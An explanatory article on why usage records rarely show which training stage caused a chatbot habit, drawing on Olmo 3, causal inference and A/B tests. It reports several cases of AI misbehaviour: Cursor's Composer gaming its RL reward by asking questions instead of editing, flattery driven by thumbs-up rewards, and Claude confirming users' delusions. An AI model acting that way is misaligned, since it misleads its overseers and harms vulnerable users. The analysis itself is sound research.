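# Why usage data rarely show which training stage caused a chatbot's behaviour

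## How a chatbot's answers are produced

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large language model and the software around it. The model is a neural network that takes in text and writes more text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set in a series of training stages. Sometimes a model picks up a habit in training that nobody asked for, such as the frequent use of goblins in metaphors that gave OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) its title. The company that runs the product can observe such a habit across millions of conversations, but identifying the training stage that caused it is much harder, partly because the stages build on one another and partly because a lot of other software sits between a user's message and the answer.

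### The training stages

Commercial developers publish little about their training, so the clearest worked example is an open one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, down to the data and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The models come in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Each size has several versions, including Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly.

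Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The data are mostly ordinary text, such as web pages, academic PDFs and computer code. The model predicts each next token, and after every batch of text an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens this way. Two shorter rounds of the same kind of training followed. The first, called midtraining, used 100 billion tokens rich in maths, code and question answering, and the second used 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. The result is the base model, which can continue a text plausibly but has had little training as an assistant. All this took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors. Post-training, which covers everything after that, took about nine days.

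In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still trains by next-token prediction, but the text is now a prompt followed by a good answer, which the model learns to imitate. Olmo 3 Think trained on about 2.3 million such examples, going through them twice. Other models wrote most of the answers. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered the maths, coding and instruction-following prompts, and DeepSeek R1, from another Chinese developer, answered the chat and safety ones. A model used this way is called a teacher model, and the answers it generates are called rollouts, a term that also covers longer sequences of actions, such as a series of web searches. The SFT checkpoint that the team kept is a weighted average of the models from two training runs with different learning rates.

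Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. Olmo 3 uses the common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, with the starting checkpoint's probabilities as the baseline. The Think version trained on 200,000 pairs. The team had a large model, Qwen3 32B, write the "better" answer in each pair and a much smaller model from the same family, with 0.6 billion weights, write the "worse" one, without anyone comparing the two answers. The model learns from the differences between the answers, including unintended ones. For instance, larger models tend to write longer answers, so a model trained on such pairs also learns to write longer answers. For the Instruct version, Ettinger and colleagues therefore dropped chat pairs in which the two answers differed by more than 100 tokens.

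Reinforcement learning (RL) needs prompts but no model answers to copy. The model writes several rollouts for each prompt, and a reward signal gives each one a score. For maths, a program compares the result with the known solution and returns 1 or 0. For code, the score comes from running tests. For open-ended chat there is nothing to check against, so another language model reads the answer and grades it between 0 and 1. The training algorithm then compares each rollout with its siblings:

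$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts for that prompt, and $A_i$ (the advantage) determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that rollout. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are right, the mean score is 0.25. The right answers get an advantage of +0.75 and become more probable, and the wrong ones get −0.25 and become less probable. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the algorithm skips the prompt. Think trained on about 105,000 prompts for roughly five days. After the release, the team continued the same run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

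| Stage | Data | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct | Checkpoint that comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining, with midtraining and long documents | Text | About 5.7 trillion tokens (32B size) | Same base model | Base model |
| SFT | Prompts with example answers | 2.3 million | 2.2 million, on top of Think's | SFT checkpoint |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of answers | 200,000 | 260,000 | DPO checkpoint |
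| RL | Prompts and reward signals | 105,000 prompts | 172,000 prompts | Final model |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar process for ChatGPT, in which a base model goes through SFT on answers that people or existing models wrote, then RL. This outline has no separate preference stage, but its reward signals are more varied than Olmo's. They reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI combines these signals with different weights, which shape the resulting model.

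### Stages on top of stages

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that each training stage builds on the ones before it, rather than adding its own separable layer of behaviour. In Olmo 3, the stages build on each other in many ways.

Every training stage starts from an existing checkpoint. RL for Olmo 3 starts from the DPO checkpoint, which came from the SFT checkpoint, which came from the base model. The published sequence can leave out a step. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which works with these checkpoints, lists the smaller Instruct model's line as base, SFT, DPO and final. But Ettinger and colleagues started Instruct's SFT stage from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model, because that improved the scores. Comparing the first two checkpoints in that list therefore shows the effect of two rounds of SFT, one of which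 used 2.3 million examples of written-out reasoning.

Earlier stages also determine what data later stages use. Before RL on the smaller Think model, the team generated eight answers to each prompt with the DPO checkpoint and removed the prompts it solved more than 62.5% of the time. A different DPO checkpoint would have left a different set of prompts. RL also trains on the model's own rollouts, so it can only reward a turn of phrase that the model already produces occasionally.

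The teacher models, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, each went through their own pretraining and post-training, and their answers can pass on some of what they learned there. The Olmo team evidently expected this, because it filtered out example answers that mentioned other model developers, and reasoning that contained many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. Such filters miss traits that nobody thought to look for. Olmo 3's full records don't help much in tracing traits inherited from the teachers, because, as the team points out, leading open-weight models such as Qwen are released without their pretraining data.

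Even the base model was already partly prepared for post-training, because its midtraining data deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces. Some of the exercises in the long-document round came from OLMo 2 Instruct, the fully trained assistant of the previous generation. Commercial developers also reuse model output. OpenAI, for example, describes using rollouts from RL as SFT data for later training. A behaviour that one model learns in its last stage of training can therefore appear in the next model at an early stage.

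### From a message to an answer

Training produces a set of weights, but people use those weights only through a product, which adds a good deal. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of ChatGPT's memory feature, gives the example of a diver who asks what to buy to use TTL, a kind of automatic flash control, with "my underwater photography setup".

The product's software, called its scaffolding, places the user's question inside a longer text before the model receives it. This text begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider or the developer. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps start every conversation with one that includes current facts about the company's products and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics objectively. Anthropic revises this prompt from time to time, but the revisions don't apply to developers who connect their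 own software to Claude. The company publishes only one version, which covers some chats with web search turned off. A menu option can also take effect through the system prompt. For example, ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, now retired, used a prompt with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic.

Two people who type the same words may send the model quite different texts because of stored memory. Since April 2024 ChatGPT has been able to save details that a user asks it to remember, and since April 2025 it has also drawn on past chats. In 2026 OpenAI introduced a more capable version of the background process that condenses those chats into an up-to-date summary. In one example, a diver got a generic shopping list without memory, along with a warning to check that the parts were compatible. With memory, the answer named the diver's camera, housing and flashes and recommended a particular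 trigger. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that two settings control memory and that users can turn on both, one or neither.

If the diver asks a follow-up question, the software has to send the earlier conversation again, because the model retains nothing between turns. This is called context handling, and it involves choosing what to leave out. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a mistake in this process. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, normally sends the model its earlier reasoning at each turn. In March 2026, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the software keep clearing it at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive to users.

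A good answer to the diver also requires current product listings, which the model gets by using a tool. In Olmo 3, the system prompt describes the available tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing. When web search is on, the answer depends partly on what the search returned that day.

A reasoning-effort setting affects how long the model works on the question. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max, all available on a single model. At lower levels, the model thinks less and makes fewer, terser tool calls. The default is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 and high for the others. A developer who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and kept the default setting therefore switched to a new model and a lower effort level at the same time.

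Sampling comes last. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A temperature setting below 1 increases the chance of drawing the likelier tokens, and a "top-p" setting of 0.95 limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Ettinger and colleagues ran most of their tests at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 but set both to 1 when they generated rollouts for RL, so most tests used different sampling settings from RL training. Because the draw is random, the diver could send the same question twice and get two different answers.

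A provider can change the system prompt, the memory system, the handling of context, the tools, the default effort and the sampling without retraining the model. In March and April 2026, Anthropic changed three of these in Claude Code (the default effort, the handling of old reasoning and a line about length in the system prompt), and users reported that Claude's answers had got worse, although the weights had not changed. Product changes also tend to arrive with new models, since Anthropic tunes Claude Code for each model before releasing it. A provider can also retrain a model without renaming it. Between May 2024 and early May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name, each with new post-training.

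### What the provider records

Providers can keep more conversations than any team could read. Anthropic's Clio tool uses a language model to summarise and group them. Providers also have users' reactions, such as thumbs up or down, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. OpenAI looks at all of these when it tests a new model on a small share of its users. Claude Code has a command for sending complaints. Providers can also link answers to product settings and to the model version that produced them. OpenAI, for example, could separate the answers of users who had chosen the Nerdy personality from everyone else's, and compare one release with the next.

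Some of this material returns to training, so records of one model's behaviour may help to shape the next model. When ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, OpenAI may use a person's chats and saved memories to improve its models, according to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*. Business and education accounts are excluded by default. Ratings can also be used in training. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

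Providers search these records for odd habits because a test measures only what its designers thought to measure. When OpenAI released that April update, none of its pre-release tests tracked flattery specifically, and the company wrote afterwards that real use helps it notice subtle changes in tone and style. Neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the Claude Code complaints at first, and the company says users' specific reports led it to the causes. No test failed because of the goblins either. A single goblin in an answer looked harmless, even charming, and the pattern became hard to miss only over several releases.

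## Why usage records leave the effect of one training stage undetermined

A provider that notices a habit like the goblins will want to know which training stage to change. Usage records cover a huge amount of real use, but they rarely show which stage is responsible, because a stage's effect is a difference between two models and users have normally talked to only one of them.

### What the effect of a stage is

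Zhang and colleagues define a stage's effect with potential outcomes, the usual notation in statistics for comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose training consists of $K$ update steps, and a set of them, $S$, makes up one stage. The effect of that stage on the model's behaviour for a prompt $x$ is

$$\tau_S = \gamma(x, \theta_K) - \gamma(x, \theta_K(0_S))$$

Here $\theta_K$ denotes the final weights and $\theta_K(0_S)$ the weights that training would have produced without the updates in $S$. The function $\gamma$ is any measure of behaviour. For a habit, a natural choice is the probability that an answer contains it. The stage effect is then how often the final model shows the habit, minus how often a model trained on every stage except $S$ would show it.

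The effect of a training stage on the final model depends on the later stages, which would have started from a different model if that stage had been skipped. Suppose a habit becomes much more common during SFT, but RL would have taught it anyway. Skipping SFT would then barely change the habit in the final model, so the effect of SFT would be close to zero. The checkpoint increment, which is the change in the habit between the start and end of SFT, would still be large.

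The effect of a training stage also depends on what "skipping" it means. Zhang and colleagues retrained some small models with parts of training left out. To skip a few batches of data, they left out those updates and let the learning-rate schedule run on as usual. To skip a whole stage, they started the next stage from the checkpoint before the skipped one and reset the schedule. Skipping is harder to define for chatbots. The Olmo team used its DPO checkpoint to choose the prompts for RL, so anyone who skips DPO must decide whether to keep those prompts or choose new ones with the SFT checkpoint. These are different experiments and may give different answers, so the claim that DPO caused a behaviour is incomplete unless we say what would have replaced DPO. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) makes the same point about heart transplants, whose effect is well defined only if the study protocol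 specifies details such as the surgical technique, the anaesthesia and the drugs given afterwards.

The definition is not very useful for pretraining as a whole. A model that skipped pretraining could hardly write a sentence, so pretraining would count as a cause of almost every habit. It makes more sense to ask about a particular dataset within pretraining, which the formula allows because $S$ can be any set of updates, even a single one.

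### Why more conversations don't help

Usage records measure the first term of the formula very well. They contain no data on the second term, because no user has talked to the model trained without the stage, and in most cases nobody has built that model.

Every conversation in the usage records comes from a model that has been through the training stage, so there are none without it to compare. In causal inference this is a failure of positivity, the condition that every treatment being compared has a probability above zero of occurring. *Causal Inference* illustrates it with a trial in which every patient receives a transplant, which can't measure the effect of transplants however many patients it enrols.

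A larger sample helps with a milder version of the problem, in which a study happens to include no untreated patients of a certain kind even though such patients exist. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call this a stochastic violation and contrast it with a deterministic one, where the missing group can't exist. Their example of a deterministic violation is the effect of pregnancy on heart disease across the whole US population, which includes many people who can't become pregnant. A statistical model can fill a stochastic gap by extrapolating from similar cases, if its assumptions are right. A deterministic gap usually requires changing the question, for instance by leaving out people who could only have had one treatment. Even that requires some group in which both treatments occur. Without one, as Zivich and colleagues point out, the data identify only the average outcome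 under the treatments people received. For a chatbot, this is the rate of the habit in the released model, which the provider already knew.

Better records about users wouldn't fix this either. Confounding, where the groups being compared also differ in other ways, is a separate problem. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* notes that without positivity, observations can't support causal conclusions even when there is no confounding.

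Suppose a chatbot was trained with pretraining, SFT and RL, and a habit appears in 12% of its answers. The table gives three ways the habit could have reached that rate.

| Where the habit mostly appeared | Base model | After SFT | After RL (released model) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| SFT | 1% | 11% | 12% |
| RL | 1% | 2% | 12% |

All three would produce the same usage data, because users meet only the model in the last column. With a random sample of a million answers, the provider could pin the rate down to 12%, give or take about 0.06 percentage points. With 100 million the margin would shrink to 0.006 points, and the three histories would still fit equally well. RL is the last stage, so skipping it would leave the SFT checkpoint, and its effect is one point in the first two histories and ten points in the third. An effect is nonidentifiable, in the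 textbook's terms, when the data are compatible with several values of it, as they are here. (For SFT, even the full table isn't enough. Its effect depends on a fourth model, one that went straight from pretraining to RL.)

### When a release changes two things

A provider that has released several models can compare them. In a second invented example, a new release has new SFT data and a new reward signal, and the habit rises from 4% of answers to 12%. Suppose for now that the users and the software stay the same. Combining the old or new SFT data with the old or new reward signal gives four possible models, and the provider has built two of them.

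| | Old reward | New reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old SFT data | 4% | Never built |
| New SFT data | Never built | 12% |

The explanation for the rise depends entirely on the two missing cells.

| New SFT data, old reward | Old SFT data, new reward | What explains the rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 4% | The SFT data |
| 4% | 12% | The reward |
| 8% | 8% | Both, four points each |
| 4% | 4% | Only the combination |
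| 12% | 12% | Either one would have been enough |

The fourth row could easily occur, because RL reinforces only phrases that the model already produces. New SFT data might introduce a phrase at a rate too low for anyone to notice, and RL with a new reward might then reinforce it. If either change were missing, the phrase would be rare or absent.

The last two rows also show that the effects of two changes don't always add up to the total. If only the combination produces the habit, undoing either change removes all eight points, so each change has an effect of eight and the sum is 16. If either change alone is enough to produce the habit, undoing just one removes none of the points, so each has an effect of zero. In both cases it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the habit came from SFT.

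Real releases change more than two things. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each deployment, the team collected conversations, trained new reward models on them, assembled new SFT data and then trained the next chat model with SFT, DPO and RL. Some versions also came with new features. In version 9 users could ask for images, and in version 10 the model began to offer them unprompted. The team credits the unprompted images, "alongside other improvements", with a further 2.1% rise in the number of people engaging. It also says the long-run growth in engagement is "not entirely attributable to model updates".

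More releases would only slowly help isolate the effect of one training stage. Suppose a company can change only five things (SFT data, preference pairs, reward models, RL prompts and product features), and each has only an old and a new form. There are then 32 combinations, and Meta's eight public versions could cover at most a quarter of them. An analyst could reduce the unknowns by assuming that the changes never interact, but would have little chance to check that assumption with usage data. In practice, each release also uses different new data and rewards, so the same change rarely occurs twice.

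### Users and software change too

So far the users and the software have stayed fixed, which they rarely do. The rate of a habit in the records at time $t$ is an average over everything that people ask:

$$R_t = \sum_u q_t(u)\, h(M_t, u, P_t, C_t)$$

In this formula, $q_t(u)$ is the share of requests of type $u$, and $h$ is the probability that an answer to such a request shows the habit. That probability depends on the model $M_t$, the system prompt $P_t$ and the scaffolding $C_t$. Training directly affects only $M_t$, but $R_t$ changes when $q_t$, $M_t$, $P_t$ or $C_t$ changes.

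A change in the mix of requests can produce the whole rise in the second invented example by itself. Suppose the habit occurs in 2% of answers about programming and 22% of answers in casual chat. If chat grows from a tenth of all requests to half, the overall rate rises from 4% to 12%, even though the weights, prompt and software haven't changed. A new release can easily cause such a shift by attracting new users or, as with Meta's images, by giving existing users something new to ask for.

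An analyst who records the type of each request can correct for differences in the mix of requests by comparing chat with chat and programming with programming. This works less well later in a conversation, because what the user says by then depends on what the model said. For example, a model that ends conversations early will have few long ones in its records, and those few may be unusual.

The system prompt and the scaffolding can change on the same day as the model, as they tend to in Claude Code. If every conversation with the new model also uses the new prompt, the records can't separate the model's effect from the prompt's, for the same reason that they can't separate the effect of new SFT data from that of a new reward.

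Medical researchers have measured how much a before-and-after comparison can distort results. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* uses patient records to compare two multiple sclerosis drugs, natalizumab and fingolimod. The main analysis included only patients who could have received either drug. Another version added patients from before fingolimod was available, who had therefore all received something else. Of all the choices the researchers tested, this one moved the result furthest from the main analysis. Comparing conversations before and after a chatbot release has the same weakness, since nobody in the earlier period could have used the new model.

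### Live experiments on single stages

A/B tests can be an exception to the argument so far. Companies often run these tests, randomly assigning users to different versions of a product at the same time. If the versions differ only in that one model was trained without a particular stage, the test identifies that stage's effect. Positivity holds because some conversations come from the model without the stage, and random assignment gives both models similar users, on the same dates and with the same software.

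*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest example to an unwanted chatbot habit. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can put a heart on an answer they like, which they do for about one answer in a thousand. The team trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it in RL alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained three chatbots in the same way except for the weight on the heart reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and randomly assigned users to one of them. Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. The share of answers containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% without the heart reward to 2.0% with the smaller weight and 2.8% with the larger one.

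This is good evidence that the heart reward caused the goodbyes. The rate rises with the weight, and the mechanism is plausible: people tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. Some doubt remains because the team describes only one chatbot at each weight. Random assignment of users shows that these three chatbots differ, but two training runs with identical settings can also produce somewhat different chatbots. The test for hearts also slightly overstates significance, because it treats prompts as independent when many come from the same person. This matters more for the 9.7% result than for the 28% one, because the 9.7% result was only just significant.

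The experiment measures the effect of rewarding hearts, not of the whole RL stage, because the chatbot with zero weight on hearts also went through RL. The size of the effect also depends on who was using the chatbot. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, so the same models would probably have produced a smaller increase among programmers.

Two other studies test RL as a whole. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Meta tool that rewrites advertisers' text. They compared a model trained with SFT on example ads with the same model after further training with RL, which used a reward model trained on past click rates. For ten weeks in 2024, they randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers one model or the other. Ads from the RL group had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.03),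 and that group created 18.5% more versions of its ads. Advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions, so the 6.7% measures the effect of having access to the RL model, not how much better its text was.

*Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Alibaba of five versions of a system that suggests follow-up questions to users of an AI assistant. One version used only a prompt, one added SFT, and three added different kinds of RL after SFT. The SFT version was already in production and served 80% of users, while the others served about 5% each. After a week, the SFT version's click-through rate was 27% higher than the prompt-only version's. The best RL version's rate was 48% higher than the prompt-only version's and 16.7% higher than the SFT version's (p = 0.003).

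The 16.7% is the effect of the last stage, RL, because the SFT version is the model without that stage. The 27% is the gain from SFT without RL, not the effect of SFT on the final system. To measure that effect, Liu and colleagues would have needed a sixth version with RL but no SFT. If that version had also reached 48%, SFT would have contributed nothing to the final click rate. Live tests suit the last stage best, since the model without it has already been trained. Measuring the effect of an earlier stage requires new training.

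A/B tests can also isolate choices within a stage. In one of Meta's tests, Nie and colleagues started from a single checkpoint and varied only the RL prompts. The model trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic scored 10.6% higher on depth of engagement than the one trained on older prompts. In another test, they varied only the RL algorithm, and one algorithm led to 1.5% more people engaging than the other. Most of the team's tests, however, compared a new version with the current one. Those tests were also randomised, but they measure the combined effect of everything that differed between the two versions. In the second invented example, such a test would confirm the eight-point rise and rule out the user mix as its cause, but it wouldn't fill in the two missing cells.

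### Dates and staged rollouts

Even without a randomised experiment, the date of a change can make some causes unlikely. If a habit triples on the day of a release, a gradual change in who uses the chatbot is an unlikely cause. Training is an unlikely cause if the habit triples on a day when only the system prompt changed. Providers that first release a model to a few users can also compare them with everyone else on the same day, although the comparison is weaker if the groups differ in other ways, such as when the first users are all paying subscribers.

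Dates are most useful when releases are small and frequent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe an extreme case in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor further trains its coding model, Composer, with RL on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. At one point Composer began to edit code less often and ask more clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a bad score on a risky task by asking a question instead of editing. The team noticed the falling edit rate in its monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the behaviour.

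Usage monitoring led the team to a training cause here, and the explanation is convincing. Only RL was running between versions, so pretraining and SFT could hardly explain a change from one day to the next. The team also knew the reward function well enough to find the flaw, and fixing it served as a rough test of the explanation. The usage records alone would have shown only that edits were falling, which could also happen if users started asking vaguer questions.

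When a large release comes every few months, the date of a change in behaviour narrows the search much less, because everything in the release arrived at once. The date also doesn't explain behaviour that was already there. In the second invented example, a sharp jump on release day would tie the extra eight points to the release, but it wouldn't explain the earlier 4%. Part of the cause may also be older than the release. For example, the release may have removed an instruction that had been suppressing a habit from pretraining.

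### Fixing a habit without finding its source

A provider arguably doesn't need to know which training stage caused a habit if it can get rid of the habit anyway, and Meta's experience supports this. Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12 of its character model, then fell over the next three versions after the team changed its guidelines for annotators and its mix of training data. The model also overused certain phrases, including "OMG", which appeared in about 4% of responses. Nie and colleagues wrote a program to remove such phrases from the SFT data and from the prompts for RL, and repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%. Because the team changed both stages together, this result doesn't show which change mattered, but Meta didn't need to know that to reduce the repetition.

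A successful fix is weak evidence of where a habit came from, even if the fix involves only one stage. An RL penalty can suppress something that the model learned in pretraining. The source matters more when the company trains its next model. If the habit came from SFT data that the company plans to reuse, it may well return and need suppressing again. If it came from a reward signal, that signal may have encouraged other habits that nobody has noticed yet.

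### Why these experiments are rare

One reason is the computing time needed to retrain a chatbot with a stage changed or left out. Han and colleagues needed 256 high-end graphics processors for one to two days to train each chatbot, even though they changed only the last stage. To skip an earlier stage, a company has to repeat everything after it. Leaving one dataset out of pretraining could mean starting again from the beginning, which would take about eight weeks for the larger Olmo 3 model. Each such run tests only one stage or dataset.

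The model also has to be fit for real users. A chatbot without safety training may be the right comparison for a researcher, but few companies would want to release it to the public. Even Meta's milder experiment had a drawback for users. The chatbot with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye at every turn, especially when the user's intent was unclear.

Detecting small effects also requires a lot of traffic. Han and colleagues' test used a million prompts per chatbot, and the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% rise in hearts still ran from about 0.7% to 18.7%. Several of Meta's early tests of its character models were too small to rule out zero effect. Jiang and colleagues say that earlier field studies of generative AI were mostly small because the models are expensive to train and deploy and researchers can seldom run large tests.

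Companies that have the traffic usually test models to decide which one to release. They measure clicks or engagement, and once they have chosen a model, they have little reason to find out which training stage produced a particular turn of phrase. They also often publish incomplete results. Liu and colleagues report relative gains but withhold the number of users and the actual click rates as commercially sensitive, and Han and colleagues removed the numbers from a chart comparing predicted with actual hearts for ten earlier models.

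## What studies of real conversations can and cannot show

Since live experiments on single training stages are rare, most evidence about a chatbot's habits in real use comes from recorded conversations. Researchers can count how often a habit appears in these records and which topics it appears with. They can also rerun the conversations, which sometimes shows what triggers the habit or whether a new model made it more common.

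### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in millions of conversations without having staff read them. A language model carries out most of the steps in the analysis (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

Clio first collects facts, called facets, about each conversation. A simple program counts the turns, and a model instructed to leave out private details answers questions such as what the user wanted done. For example, one user in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model. Clio summarized this conversation in one sentence as a request for code or guidance for that purpose.

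Next, Clio converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm groups nearby embeddings into a chosen number of clusters, often thousands. Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. Claude then reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, and a final check removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Claude also arranges the clusters into broader ones that analysts can browse. The question about the graphics processor ended up in a cluster about developing large language models, inside a broader one on machine learning, inside a very broad one about explaining concepts and solving problems. Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

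Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's steps separately and together. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, when the summary left some topics out. In a check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in their cluster. To test the whole process, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful topics, partly because Claude was evasive about such material. The privacy measures also worked well. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, about 10% contained private information, but only 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions did.

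The accuracy tests mostly concern topics, so they don't show whether Clio would detect a habit in the model's writing. Clio summarises a conversation about a Python bug by its topic, even if the model's answer compared the bug to a goblin. An analyst could set Clio to check for odd metaphors instead, but would first have to suspect that the model uses them.

Clio's summaries also lose details that matter for questions about causes. If a cluster's description mentions lavish praise for business plans, it may not make clear whether users asked for the praise or Claude offered it unprompted. The summaries don't preserve the exact wording, so nobody can rerun the conversations from them. A new habit may be in a cluster too small to keep. Because the clusters don't track individual users, they can't show whether the same users got different answers after an update or different users arrived.

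Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's output as leads that need further checking. For safety investigations, Anthropic keeps the small clusters, can link results to accounts, and lets a few authorised staff read flagged conversations. This recovers much of the lost detail, but even the full text of a conversation can't show what a model trained without a given stage would have written.

### A year of rated conversations

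In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They call this disempowerment potential. In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' delusions about being watched, or wrote their messages to romantic partners word for word.

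A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. It also rated "amplifying factors", such as emotional attachment to Claude and signs that the user was vulnerable. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard when there are only four levels.

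In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, distorted beliefs were the most common severe form, occurring in about one in 1,300 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

One week of data can't show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues therefore used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. They sampled about 42,857 from each month between October 2024 and October 2025, plus 6,475 from part of November, for a total of 563,612. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The amplifying factors also became more common, especially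 vulnerability, which by November reached a moderate level in about 4% of rated conversations. Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs began to increase in June, reached about 1% in August and then partly fell back.

The same classifiers rated the whole period, so a change in measurement is unlikely to explain the increase. The release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 is an obvious possible cause, because it coincided with the increase. Several other explanations also fit, so Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to any model version.

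### Changes in what people ask for

One alternative is that people brought Claude more personal problems. A change in the mix of requests can raise a habit's overall rate even if the model stays the same. For example, if a habit occurs in 1 of every 1,000 technical chats and 20 of every 1,000 personal chats, its overall rate rises when personal chats grow from 10% to 25% of traffic.

| | Before | After |
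| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical chats (1 per 1,000) | 90% of traffic, adding 0.9 | 75% of traffic, adding 0.75 |
| Personal chats (20 per 1,000) | 10% of traffic, adding 2.0 | 25% of traffic, adding 5.0 |
| Habit per 1,000 chats overall | 2.9 | 5.75 |

An analyst can remove the effect of the changed mix by reweighting, which means calculating every month's rate as if the mix of topics had stayed the same:

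$$R^*_t = \sum_d w_d \, r_{d,t}$$

Here $r_{d,t}$ is the rate of the habit in domain $d$ during month $t$, and $w_d$ is a fixed share for that domain. With the original shares of 90% and 10%, the reweighted rate is 2.9 before and after, so the apparent rise disappears. If the model had changed so that the habit occurred in 30 of every 1,000 personal chats, the reweighted rate would have risen to 0.9 + 3.0 = 3.9.

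Sharma and colleagues made a simpler check of the same kind by looking at the trend within domains. The six domains with the most disempowerment potential, including mental health and personal relationships, all became more common among the rated conversations, which probably explains part of the overall rise. But the rates also rose within these domains, so the shift in topics can't explain all of it.

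Reweighting doesn't help when the users within a domain change. Suppose the personal chats in the example are either everyday questions, where the habit occurs 10 times per 1,000, or crises, where it occurs 60 times. If a fifth of personal chats are crises, the average is 20. If the share of crises doubles, the average becomes 30, and the reweighted overall rate rises to 3.9, as it did when the model changed. An analyst who could tell the two kinds of chat apart could reweight again with finer categories. But some differences between users, such as how much they trust Claude, may not be visible in the text.

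The rise in vulnerability could reflect a change of this sort, and Sharma and colleagues consider three explanations. Users' lives may have become harder, though the team finds this unlikely because vulnerability in the whole population shouldn't follow such a clear trend. Users may have become more comfortable talking about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations.

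The model could also have contributed to the change in users. Sharma and colleagues point out that new releases may affect who uses Claude and how they behave. People may also confide more in a model that seems more understanding. If so, holding vulnerability constant would remove part of the model's effect from the comparison.

### Conversations that users chose to rate

Using rated conversations creates another problem, because whether someone rates a conversation depends on both the user and the answer. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as helpful or problematic, so the sample probably contains too many of both.

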